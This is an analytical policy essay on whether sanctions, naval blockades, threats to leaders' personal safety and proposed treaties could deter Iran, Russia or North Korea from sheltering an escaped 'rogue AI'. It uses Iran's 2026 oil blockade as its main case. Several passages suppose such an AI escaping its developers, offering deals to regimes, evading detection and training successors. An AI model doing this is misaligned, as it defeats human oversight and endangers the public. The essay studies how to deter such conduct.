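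The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 had no visible effect on Iran's oil production. IEA figures in Iran Daily's *IEA data shows surge in Iranian crude oil output* show that Iran pumped 3.5 million barrels a day that November, the same as in October and 110,000 more than in December 2024. Chinese refiners did pause some purchases, and unsold oil built up at sea. But the UN sanctions had never banned Iranian oil exports, and American sanctions could only deter buyers, shipowners and banks, so Iran could keep exporting as long as enough of them were still willing to deal with it.

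### The blockade of Iran

The war at first strengthened Iran's position in the oil market. In March and April its crude exports reached 1.85 million barrels a day, by Kpler's count, while all other crude passing through the Strait of Hormuz fell to as little as 300,000. On 13 April the US Navy began stopping ships travelling to and from Iran. Kpler's *The US may not need more strikes on Iran as blockade tightens* found that no tanker loaded with Iranian crude had crossed the blockade line since.

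Tankers already inside the Gulf could still load but could not leave, and they soon began to fill up. In early June Kpler (2026) recorded a supertanker taking on 2 million barrels at Kharg, the first to load there since early May. The United States lifted the blockade later that month under a preliminary deal with Iran and restored it on 14 July, after the deal collapsed. Iran loaded no crude onto tankers in September or October, according to Bloomberg's tracking in gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026).

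| Period | Crude loaded, barrels a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 1.9 million | IEA, in Infrastructure Brief |
| Two weeks before the blockade | 2.1 million | Kpler |
| First weeks of the blockade | 640,000 | Kpler |
| May 2026 | 260,000 | Kpler |
| August 2026 | 248,000 | Kpler |
| September and October 2026 | None detected | Bloomberg, in gCaptain |

World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026) reports that Kpler also counted no crude exports in September, for the first time since it began monitoring Iran in 2013. Other trackers differ slightly on when loading stopped. The maritime intelligence firm Windward saw seven tankers load almost 6 million barrels between 27 July and 17 September, and none afterwards. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran's Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* reports that satellite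 images of Kharg from 18 September to 1 November showed no ships with their transmitters off at either terminal. Windward could not rule out tankers loading between satellite passes. Shafaq News' *Iraq's oil exports rise 9.5% in October* repeats a similar warning from Bloomberg, since many ships in the Gulf now sail with their transmitters off.

Production figures help show how much oil Iran could have been smuggling. In April its output fell by only 130,000 barrels a day, to 2.95 million, by the estimate of Argus Media, a price-reporting company. Iran still had room to store oil in tanks on land and in old tankers, although Donald Trump predicted on 26 April that its oil infrastructure would "explode from within" in about three days because the oil had nowhere to go. *Iranian Crude Transfer and Expanded U.S. Blockade* (thecrudelife, 2026) reports that by October the IEA put output at about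 1.86 million barrels a day, compared with 3.4 million before the war. Iran's own refineries were processing around 1.96 million barrels a day in June. Some of that was probably condensate, which the output figure leaves out, so Iran might have had a few hundred thousand barrels a day of crude to spare in October. It could not have been secretly exporting anything like its pre-war volume, unless it was emptying its storage.

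Iranian officials have given conflicting accounts. Iran Daily's *US blockade fails to halt Iranian 1.4m bpd crude exports in April* used an IEA figure to argue that the blockade was leaking. But the blockade covered only the last 18 days of April, and 12 days at the earlier rate of 2.1 million barrels a day would account for 60 percent of the month's total. On 30 November the acting oil minister, Hamid Bovard, said that production was stable and that Iran had "tactics for selling oil that we don't disclose", but production could be stable at half its old level. Iran's central bank governor had said in August that exports had "virtually stopped", and President Masoud Pezeshkian later acknowledged on national television, "We have no money." Pezeshkian's government was cutting subsidies and may have wanted to make the cuts look unavoidable. But a government at war has strong reasons to hide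 a lack of money, so his admission is better evidence than Bovard's statement.

### What still gets out

Crude is easier to stop than other fuels because it travels in large ships from very few terminals. Kpler counted over 180 cargoes of cooking gas, refined fuels, bitumen and petrochemicals that left Iran during the blockade, and the Wall Street Journal valued them at about $1 billion. More than a third went to the Emirates, which had announced a halt to trade with Iran in August. Others reached China, India, Pakistan and the Houthi movement in Yemen, which taxes fuel imports. Reuters data in Arab News' *Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows* (2026) also show hidden shipments of cooking gas and jet fuel. Kpler found at least 45 cargoes of cooking gas, but its competitor Vortexa found 19.

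The billion dollars is about 4 percent of what crude and condensate would have earned over the same number of days at the 2025 rate. Iran already exported these other products before the war, so they don't replace any of the lost crude income. Petrochemicals, its second-largest source of foreign money, had fallen 63 percent between early 2026 and August.

Iran's largest remaining outlet for oil may be Iraq. Fereidun Fesharaki of the consultancy FGE NexantECA told Bloomberg in November that 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day of Iranian oil were still reaching the market through Iraq. At $90 a barrel, that would be worth $7 billion to $10 billion a year, far more than all the fuel cargoes. Traders blend the oil with Iraqi crude to disguise it, and Iran would have to accept a low price. Fesharaki's figure is hard to confirm. A road tanker holds about 200 barrels, so moving this much by road would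 take at least a thousand lorries a day. Fesharaki did not think the income would keep Iran from running out of money by the end of November.

Iran also sends some fuel oil to Russia across the Caspian Sea, where the United States has no naval forces. On 7 November, US Central Command, which enforces the blockade, set up a task force to disrupt trade on that route and over Iran's land borders. Ten days later, two tankers with their transmitters off transferred about 200,000 barrels of crude between them near Kharg, the first such transfer since July. In response, Central Command announced that it could seize any ship that takes on Iranian cargo at sea, even one that has never entered Iranian waters. The American campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran reported on 1 December that it had no evidence of any Iranian crude tanker escaping the blockade since 12 July.

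About 200 days into the blockade, Central Command said it had prevented more than $33 billion of oil exports. If Iran would otherwise have shipped 1.85 million barrels a day, that estimate implies a price of about $89 a barrel, which is near the world price but does not include the discount on Iranian oil. A $9 discount would reduce the loss to about $30 billion. Some of the revenue is also only delayed. *Iran Is Being Forced to Do the Unthinkable* (Carlin, 2026) reports that Kpler counted 43 million barrels still inside the blockade area in late November. Iran could sell these for somewhat less than $4 billion if the blockade ended.

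### How long Iran could hold out

Iran kept earning money from oil that had already left the Gulf. In August, it had more than 80 million barrels outside the blockade zone, which Kpler thought could bring in revenue for another five or six months. By early November, Windward counted only about 9.6 million barrels aboard Iranian-linked tankers across Asia and the Indian Ocean, though its count left out ships with their transmitters off. A regime that accepted a rogue AI's offer on the day a blockade began might therefore have most of a year before the money ran out, though that is faster than China's pressure on North Korea worked in 2016 and 2017.

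The blockade has done damage well beyond the oil industry. In August, Iran consumed 135 million litres of petrol a day but produced only 121 million. By then, imports of wheat, maize and soybeans had fallen below their usual range, and the government has since struggled to pay its employees. The blockade has cut Iran's income, but it has not produced major concessions from a government already at war. Fortune (2026) reported in August that experts doubted the suffering of ordinary citizens would sway Iran's rulers.

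The blockade also cost other countries money, though less as time went on. Oil prices rose in October to their highest in six months, partly because Trump was threatening new attacks on Iran. *Gulf oil exports edge down in November* (Ghaddar and Adomaitis, Reuters) reports continuing attacks on tankers, including at least 16 supertankers that month, but Iran's Arab neighbours were still exporting more than 83 percent as much as before the war. The IEA now expects world supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026, according to *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (Business Standard). The world can therefore do without Iranian crude, and the United States is under less economic pressure to let it back onto the market.

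### Russia's income and the attacks on it

Oil and gas taxes brought the Russian federal government about 8.5 trillion roubles in 2025, or 23 percent of its revenue, down from 30 percent the year before. The 2026 budget, drawn up before the Iran war, assumed about 22 percent. Low oil prices and a strong rouble explain much of the fall, but sanctions contributed. After the American sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russian exports at first continued "largely unabated", according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* for November 2025. The December report showed them down by about 400,000 barrels a day, to 6.9 million. Export revenue for November 2025 was $11 billion, a quarter less than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises oil demand forecast upward on improving economic outlook*.

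The war on Iran then pushed oil prices up, and the IEA named Russia as a chief beneficiary, as Al Jazeera's *Global oil demand to plunge amid disruptions caused by war on Iran* reported in April. Higher prices bring the Russian treasury more revenue per barrel, even if Russia sells no more oil. Blockading one sanctioned exporter is therefore likely to enrich the others for a while.

Ukraine has tried to reduce this income by force. An attack on the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk in November 2025 stopped oil loading there for about two days. Strikes on refineries have had longer-lasting effects. By July 2026 Russian refining was at historic lows, according to the IEA report summarised in Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA*. In November the agency said the attacks were choking off Russian diesel exports when diesel prices were at a record (The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time*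 (2026)). But Russia can still export the crude that damaged refineries can't process, which may help explain India's record purchases in July. Russia still produced 8.67 million barrels a day in October, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads OPEC+ production recovery toward pre-war levels*. A year earlier it had produced about 9.4 million, so Ukraine's campaign has had a much smaller effect than the American blockade on Iran.

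European governments occasionally board tankers from Russia's shadow fleet. France stopped the Boracay in September 2025 and the Grinch in January 2026, then let each sail on within weeks. Russia has sometimes resisted. When Estonia tried to stop a tanker called the Jaguar in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace. In January 2026, however, the United States seized the Marinera, a tanker linked to Venezuelan oil that had switched to a Russian flag during the chase. Russia protested the seizure but did not use force to prevent it.

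### A blockade of Russia or North Korea

Pipelines would protect only a limited share of Russia's oil exports. Those to China, including the route through Kazakhstan, carry about 800,000 barrels of crude a day, or roughly an eighth of the total. A gas pipeline to China would also keep running. Most of Russia's other oil exports leave by sea, and it could not quickly build enough pipelines to replace the ships.

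Geography and the oil market would make a blockade of Russia much harder, though. Nearly all of Iran's crude leaves from one island and passes through one strait, while Russia exports from the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Arctic and the Pacific. The blockading navies would need either to control several seas at once or to have Denmark and Turkey cooperate in their straits. The blockade would also remove about 6 million barrels a day from the world market, three times what Iran was exporting. The IEA expects a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, which the blockade would turn into a severe shortage. Governments would be very unlikely to accept that merely because they suspected Russia of hosting a rogue AI.

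A blockade would also risk war with a nuclear power. Ukraine has struck Russian ports and refineries without provoking a nuclear response, but it was already at war with Russia. An American blockade of Russia's Pacific terminals would start a new war and stop oil bound for China. China has so far tolerated losing most of its Iranian oil, but Russia supplies about twice as large a share of China's oil imports. Seizing individual tankers far from Russia, as France and the United States have done, is a more credible threat. It would raise Russia's shipping costs and the discounts its buyers demand, but Russia would keep most of its oil income.

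North Korea earns almost nothing from oil and imports nearly all it uses. A year's imports under the UN caps are only about as much as Iran was loading every two and a half days in late 2025. Losing this supply would quickly ground aircraft and stop army lorries, but it would not necessarily shut down a data centre, since North Korea generates its electricity mainly from coal and hydropower. A naval blockade could not cut off the supply, because Chinese crude arrives by pipeline and Russia can send fuel by rail.

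### What Iran has left to lose

Iran could still have been punished much more severely in 2025. Despite decades of American sanctions and the return of UN sanctions, it earned perhaps $40 billion a year from oil, and the US Navy could have stopped nearly all of its seaborne crude. If Iran had been considering a rogue AI's offer then, a credible threat of blockade would have put more at risk than any sanction still available.

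The same threat would have little force in December 2026, because Washington has already carried it out. In the rule for hosting, the loss of crude exports no longer counts toward L, and the regime needs money more badly, which makes the AI's offer more attractive. The four-premise argument therefore describes Iran better after the blockade than under sanctions alone. But the blockade would also make it harder for an AI to operate there, since its chips would have to come overland, across the Caspian or past American warships.

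Iran could still lose the trade through Iraq and the fuel shipments, and an attack on Kharg could leave it unable to export oil for years after a peace. Iran also depends on American permission for some of its imports. Central Command told reporters in early December that it had let about 115 vessels through on humanitarian grounds, according to Gulf News' *US challenges Iran over Hormuz blockade*. The United States could refuse such ships, but few governments would support starving Iranians because their rulers had sheltered an AI.

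Iran's biggest potential loss from hosting a rogue AI is the chance to sell its oil freely again. That gives its rulers a reason to refuse only if they think refusing would help end the blockade. On 1 December Trump told reporters that the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form."

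## The personal safety of leaders

When the blockade stopped most of Iran's oil income, the government cut subsidies, so ordinary Iranians bore part of the loss. Rulers can pass on economic losses from sanctions in this way, but they cannot pass on their own imprisonment or death.

In July 2025 the US Treasury accused the son of Ali Shamkhani, one of Iran's most senior security officials, of running a shipping empire that carried Iranian and Russian oil. That trade pays well largely because sanctions keep ordinary shippers out of it, so if the accusation is right, sanctions made the family richer while making the country poorer. But the money could not protect Shamkhani from air strikes. He survived an Israeli attack on his home in June 2025, but on 28 February 2026 an Israeli and American strike on a shelter in Tehran killed him, the supreme leader Ali Khamenei, the defence minister and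 two top commanders, according to Ynetnews' *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*.

### How rulers lose office

In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that a war that is costly for a state need not be costly for its leader. Much depends on what happens to leaders who fall. Goemans examined this in *Which Way Out?* (2008), using data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Only 8 percent of those who left office by their country's normal rules, for example by retiring or losing an election, suffered exile, prison or death within a year. The figure was 80 percent for those who lost office in breach of the rules, usually by force. About 41 percent of this group went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died violently.

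Foreign states directly deposed only 43 of these leaders, while domestic forces removed more than ten times as many. Rulers have therefore had more to fear from their own officers than from foreign armies, which could make a rogue AI's offer more attractive to a ruler than to his country. A system that uncovered a plot by reading the generals' messages could be very valuable to the ruler even if it did nothing for the economy. It could also help the plotters if they offered it better terms.

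Goemans also found that defeat in a war or an international crisis makes a leader more likely to lose office by force, but no more likely to lose it in the regular way. If a ruler handed over an AI after a public ultimatum and his officers saw it as a defeat, he could therefore be in more danger at home than before.

Goemans and Alexandre Debs later built the fate of leaders into a model of bargaining between states. In their model, a leader concedes more to avoid war if the dispute has little effect on his hold on power and if losing office would not be very unpleasant. They found that the model predicted which kinds of dictatorship get involved in wars. A dictator who expects to die if he loses power should be among the least willing to make concessions that could weaken him.

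Fear of prison or death also changes the rule for hosting. In the earlier example, rulers who passed three-quarters of the lost trade on to the population had an expected loss of 7.2, less than their gain of 8. That example assumed that losing power would leave them with 0. If prison or death is worth −20 to a ruler, removal means a loss of 60 instead of 40. His expected loss rises to 9.6, so hosting is no longer worthwhile. Past sanctions do not reduce this extra loss.

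### Which rulers sanctions help to unseat

Sanctions can also endanger a ruler's position directly. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tested this in *Dealing with tyranny* (2010) with data on sanctions and authoritarian governments from 1960 to 1997. They expected the effect to depend on how a dictator keeps his supporters. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2016), on a later book by the same two men, gives post-Mao China as an example of party rule, Pinochet's Chile as an example of military rule, and Gaddafi's Libya as an example of personalist rule, which centres on one man.

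Personalist rulers depend heavily on outside money, such as foreign aid and taxes on trade, to reward their followers. Escribà-Folch and Wright found that sanctions made these rulers more likely to lose office, whether by regular means or through coups. Party and military governments under sanctions collected more tax and spent more on repression and on winning support. Sanctions had little effect on how long their leaders stayed in office.

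Wright and Escribà-Folch have since listed Russia, North Korea and Venezuela among the personalist dictatorships. If their result applies, sanctions should put Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un at more risk than most dictators, yet both have kept power under some of the heaviest sanctions on record. One likely reason is that China and other buyers still supply the money that pays for loyalty. China could therefore threaten Kim himself, as well as his country's economy, by cutting off trade.

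### Exile and prosecution

A ruler in danger may prefer to leave if he has somewhere safe to go. According to Goemans, Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978 mainly to deal with a threat from his own army. When Tanzanian forces and Ugandan rebels closed in on his capital the next year, he fled and eventually settled in Saudi Arabia. Muammar Gaddafi also had offers of sanctuary in 2011, but he fought on until rebels killed him. The International Criminal Court (ICC) had issued a warrant for his arrest that June.

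Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* argues that the spread of international prosecution has changed leaders' decisions about going into exile. Leaders implicated in atrocities used to flee abroad at almost the same rate as other leaders. Now that they risk extradition, they are about six times less likely to flee than other leaders. Prosecution may discourage some atrocities, but it also gives a ruler who has already committed them a reason to stay in power and prolong a war.

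Exile is still possible for a leader with a strong enough protector. Syria was under heavy American and European sanctions when rebels took Damascus in December 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow, where Russia gave him asylum. French judges and Syria's new government have since sought his arrest, so his safety depends on Russia continuing to refuse to hand him over. An Iranian leader might hope for the same treatment from Moscow, or a North Korean leader from Beijing. Either could lose his only refuge if he had sheltered an AI that went on to attack Russian or Chinese networks, even if nobody punished him while he was in power.

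It is much harder to see who would take in Putin. On 17 March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for his arrest over the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. The court has no police and relies on its member states to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, received him in September 2024 without arresting him, and Tajikistan did the same in October 2025, but he stayed away from the 2023 BRICS summit in South Africa. The warrant limits his travel but is little danger to him as long as he controls Russia. It could become dangerous if a successor wanted better relations with Europe. Serbia sent its former president Slobodan Milošević to a UN tribunal in The Hague less than nine months after he lost power.

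Putin already faces an ICC warrant, so a second one for hosting a rogue AI would add almost nothing to his troubles. The four-premise argument is right about him as far as prosecution goes. Other governments would also struggle to offer him relief in return for refusing an AI, because the UN Security Council can suspend an ICC case for only a year at a time.

### The seizure of Maduro

President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela was another isolated ruler who still had something to lose under sanctions. The United States sanctioned him personally in 2017 and the state oil company in 2019, and he remained in office. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized him and his wife, Cilia Flores, in a night raid on Caracas. *Judge sets June 1, 2027 for trial of Nicolás Maduro, wife* (Fisher, 2026) reports that both have been in a federal jail in Brooklyn ever since.

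Maduro's trial was to cover drug and firearms charges (Deese, *Ex-Venezuelan dictator Nicolas Maduro and wife scheduled for June 2027 trial*, 2026). In October prosecutors added a charge of conspiracy to commit torture. It carries up to 20 years in prison, and some of the other charges carry up to life (La Opinión, *Defensa de Maduro pide retirar cargo de torturas en EE.UU*, 2026). Maduro's lawyers argue that he has immunity as a head of state. Prosecutors replied on 30 November that the US government had decided he has none and that Venezuela had not claimed immunity for him (The Rio Times, *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity*, 2026). The judge will hear arguments on 17 December.

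Maduro's government fared much better than he did. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the United States recognised her and restored diplomatic relations. Orinoco Tribune's *US Judge Seals Parts of President Maduro's Sovereign Immunity Filing*, a report sympathetic to Maduro, describes his lawyers' complaint that recognising her was illogical, since he had appointed her. The government's survival could still frighten other rulers, because officials who expect to keep their posts after the ruler is gone have less reason to risk their lives defending him. Washington could make the same offer to the officials around a ruler who hosts an AI.

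Maduro may have tried to leave before the raid. Reuters reported in December 2025 that he told Donald Trump by phone that he would leave if he and his family received full amnesty, including an end to an ICC case, and that Trump refused most of his requests. If the report is accurate, Maduro's fear of prosecution helped keep him in Caracas, as Krcmaric's argument would suggest.

The raid is a better guide to what could happen to Iran's leaders than to what could happen to Kim or Putin, because Venezuela had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. But it shows that a ruler who has survived years of sanctions can still be captured in one night.

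### Who rules Iran now

Iran's political system also survived the death of its ruler. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The strike of 28 February had badly wounded him and killed his wife and one of their sons, according to Ynetnews. He missed his father's public funeral ceremonies in July, and The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026) reports that officials blamed severe security risks.

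The younger Khamenei's protection relies on keeping him away from electronics and visitors. In April, Rediff's *Mojtaba Khamenei governs Iran via secret 'human chain'* cited a New York Times report that couriers carry sealed, handwritten messages to him by car and motorcycle, partly along back roads. Senior commanders stay away because they fear Israel could follow them to his hiding place. A former Iranian official told Ynetnews that nobody uses an electronic device near him and that a doctor and a nurse are always with him. According to i24NEWS's *Iran*, a diplomat told the Financial Times that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had sole charge of his protection, which analysts took as a sign of deep mistrust within Iran's leadership.

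On paper, Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has the final say. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian runs the government and Ahmad Vahidi commands the Guards. Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander, is secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, whose decisions take effect only once the supreme leader confirms them.

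Outsiders cannot tell how much Mojtaba Khamenei decides. In August, Iranian media released an undated clip of him lasting less than 15 seconds (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*). An Iranian diplomat claimed in October that the president had recently spent seven hours with him (NDTV Profit's *Iranian Diplomat Reveals Why Iran's Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei Can't Appear* (2026)), but no independent source has confirmed a recent public appearance (Sakshi Post's *Iran's Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei "Fully Healthy" and Running the Country*). Azarmehr (2026), a committed opponent of the regime, believes that a council of six men governs in Khamenei's name (*Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*).

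A rogue AI would have trouble negotiating with a leader who allows no electronics near him. It would probably have to approach the Guards, who control access to him and might shelter it without asking him. If they did, other governments would have to threaten the commanders who made the decision instead of threatening to kill the supreme leader.

Leaders in hiding would want to keep well away from the AI's data centre, because its deliveries, power lines and network connections could each give foreign intelligence services a lead. But Khamenei urgently needs to know how Israel finds its targets, so an AI that could expose spies and compromised phones might be worth more to him than to almost any other ruler.

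### How Putin and Kim protect themselves

Putin and Kim were taking elaborate precautions well before 2026. Gleb Karakulov, an officer in Putin's security service who defected in 2022, said Putin does not use a mobile phone or the internet and prefers to travel by armoured train. He also said Putin has identical offices in several places so that television footage does not reveal where he is. Kim took an armoured train to Beijing in September 2025. South Korea's intelligence service told legislators in October 2024 that Kim's guards were using vehicles that jam communications and had looked into equipment for detecting drones.

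Outsiders have only patchy information about these arrangements, and some of it comes from hostile governments or defectors. Still, both men accept considerable inconvenience to stay alive, which is good evidence that they have something to lose. A threat might still fail, because a ruler who trusts his precautions could ignore it.

### What other rulers may have learned

Foreign states deposed the 43 leaders in Goemans's data over 85 years, or about one every two years. In 2026 the United States removed Maduro and, within eight weeks, helped kill Khamenei. Both men led heavily sanctioned states, and each lost far more in a day than further sanctions could have taken from him. A ruler who thought such an attack almost impossible now has reason to consider it more likely. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of removal after detection was enough to make hosting not worth the risk.

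Rulers could also conclude from the same events that restraint does not protect them. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Khamenei's restraint was only partial, since Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and supplied weapons to groups across the region, but he had stopped short of building a bomb and died anyway. North Korea had already drawn a similar conclusion from Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. After Western governments began bombing Libya in 2011, the North Korean foreign ministry described the 2003 deal as a way of disarming the country before invading it.

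Whether this second lesson makes hosting more likely depends on how much danger a ruler thinks hosting would add. In the earlier example, hosting carried a 12 percent chance of removal (0.6 × 0.2). If the ruler believes he has a 10 percent chance of removal even if he refuses the AI, hosting adds only two percentage points. His expected loss from hosting then falls from 9.9 to 5.9, which is less than the gain of 8, so hosting is worthwhile. But if he believes hosting would raise his risk from 10 to 22 percent, the expected loss is still 9.9, and he should refuse.

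Mojtaba Khamenei may be close to the first case. He already lives as though the United States and Israel are trying to kill him, so threatening to kill him for hosting an AI may add little. A believable promise to leave him alone if he refuses could have more effect. He seems to want some kind of settlement. Outlook India reported that on 9 November Pezeshkian said Khamenei had told officials to negotiate an end to the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States. The order may have come from the men around him, but they also have their own lives to protect.

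Kim and Putin have more personal safety left to lose. No government openly seeks to kill either man, and hosting a rogue AI could change that if another government were willing to attack the leader of a nuclear power.

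## Whether hosting would be treated as grounds for attack

No treaty permits an attack on a government for sheltering a rogue AI, and no government appears to have threatened to launch one. But some writers on AI policy want states to stop dangerous AI projects by force if necessary, and governments have often attacked militants on another state's territory. A ruler deciding whether to host a rogue AI would have to guess whether other governments would attack his data centre on similar grounds.

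### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested that a rogue AI might ally with states. In March 2025 he, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter dangerous AI projects, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It applies to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A state that built one could dominate all the others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

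Under MAIM, states would begin by spying on a rival's project and covertly interfering with it, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could use cyberattacks to cut off power or cooling at its data centres, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The proposal recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

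Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is aimed at projects to build a superintelligence, not at states that shelter an escaped AI. The case for attacking a host could be stronger, because control has already been lost. But sabotage would be less effective. Training a leading model takes months on many thousands of chips, so repeated interruptions can ruin it. An escaped model has finished its training, and its weights would probably fit on a few storage drives. After an attack, the host could restart it anywhere with enough chips.

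Critics doubt that MAIM would work even against the projects it was designed for. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that states could miss a rival's progress because they mostly watch chips, power use and buildings, while the decisive advance might be in software. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued that a bid for superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, has no unmistakable starting point, so neither side would know exactly what would provoke the other. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, questioned whether a state would risk war by attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects.

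One of the three, Karl Mueller, has since helped to develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster, partly by making AI systems more resilient, instead of trying to restrict the pace of progress. A government that followed this advice might tolerate a hosted AI for longer than a government that believed in MAIM.

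Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered the critics in September 2025. They argued that deterrence does not require perfect information, and that a large AI project is hard to hide from foreign spies. They suggested that the threshold could be the point when AI systems begin to carry out AI research without people, and noted that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades. They acknowledged the concern about escalation, but thought letting a rival race towards superintelligence unopposed would be more dangerous than threatening to sabotage the rival's project.

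These replies are less convincing for a host. Running a trained AI takes fewer chips and engineers than building one, so spies have less to find. The threshold seems clearer, since a government either protects the AI or does not, but officials can make that choice in private and deny it afterwards.

### A draft agreement that allows force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, has written the threat of force into a draft international agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) claims that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI by present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the agreement's full text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI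 training, bans some research and monitors AI chips.

Article XII of the draft allows a member to take "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state is developing or deploying superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

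North Korea, Iran and Russia would pass through the early stages quickly, because other governments have already applied most of these measures to them for other reasons. Some severe sanctions remain unused, such as those on large Chinese banks, but a government in a hurry could reasonably say it had tried the rest. Existing sanctions would then bring an attack closer, whereas in the four-premise argument they are only a reason why further punishment would do these states little harm.

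Hosting would not always count as a violation. The trigger for force is developing or deploying superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An escaped system might fall well short of this. But the draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so a host would be in violation if it let the AI train a much larger successor. Members also could not keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost any useful data centre would be over the limit.

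A state could not escape these rules by refusing to join. Members would normally deny chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, who would remain open to attack. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.

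The two versions would treat Russia differently. In the agreement, the council that runs the coalition starts with only the United States and China, and it approves surprise inspections by consensus. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a council of fifteen that would decide by majority and include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so Russia would have a seat but no veto.

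Both drafts forbid members to use an attack as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory. The attacker must state publicly what would make it stop, and must stop once the state has given up or destroyed the chips. These limits give a host some assurance, but remove the threat that rulers probably fear most. The threat of a limited attack could still deter some of them. In the earlier example, a regime that lost its data centre on detection, before the AI had delivered anything, had an expected gain of 3.2 and an expected loss of 3 from further sanctions. If it also lost 1 in buildings and prestige in the attack, the expected loss would rise to 3.6, and hosting would no longer be worthwhile.

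That calculation assumes a 60 percent chance of detection, but the actual chance would depend heavily on the size of the data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find one with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A government that lent an AI a few hundred chips in an existing military facility might escape notice for a long time, though the AI could do less for it with so few chips.

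Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, so the precedents they list are better evidence of how governments behave than the agreement is. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In each case, governments attacked a sanctioned state over weapons it was not known to possess, and that state could not have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

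### Self-defence on another state's territory

Without a new agreement, a government that attacked a host would have to justify itself under the UN Charter. The Charter bans the use of force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but Russia would veto that if it were the host and might do so if the host were one of the other two. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

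States have stretched Article 51 to cover militants abroad through the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. It allows a country attacked by an armed group based in another country to use force against the group there, without the host government's consent, if that government will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on this reasoning when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014.

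A 2016 survey by the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks found about ten governments that had clearly endorsed the doctrine. They included the United States, Britain, Germany, Turkey and Israel, but also Russia. In September 2002 Vladimir Putin threatened to use force against Chechen fighters in Georgia if Georgia did not deal with them. Iran has repeatedly struck Kurdish and other armed groups in Iraq and called it self-defence. Russia and Iran would certainly object if another state used the same argument against them, but their own use of it would make a principled objection difficult.

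Many other governments reject the doctrine or have never accepted it. Brazil and Mexico have argued that it weakens the ban on force, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, opposes any reinterpretation of Article 51. These are largely the same neutral countries whose approval Russia works hardest to keep, and the United States would probably lose some of their votes if it relied on this doctrine alone to attack a host. The International Court of Justice has not adopted the doctrine either. In 2005 the court rejected Uganda's claim to have acted in self-defence in Congo, after finding no proof that the Congolese government was involved in the rebel attacks on Uganda.

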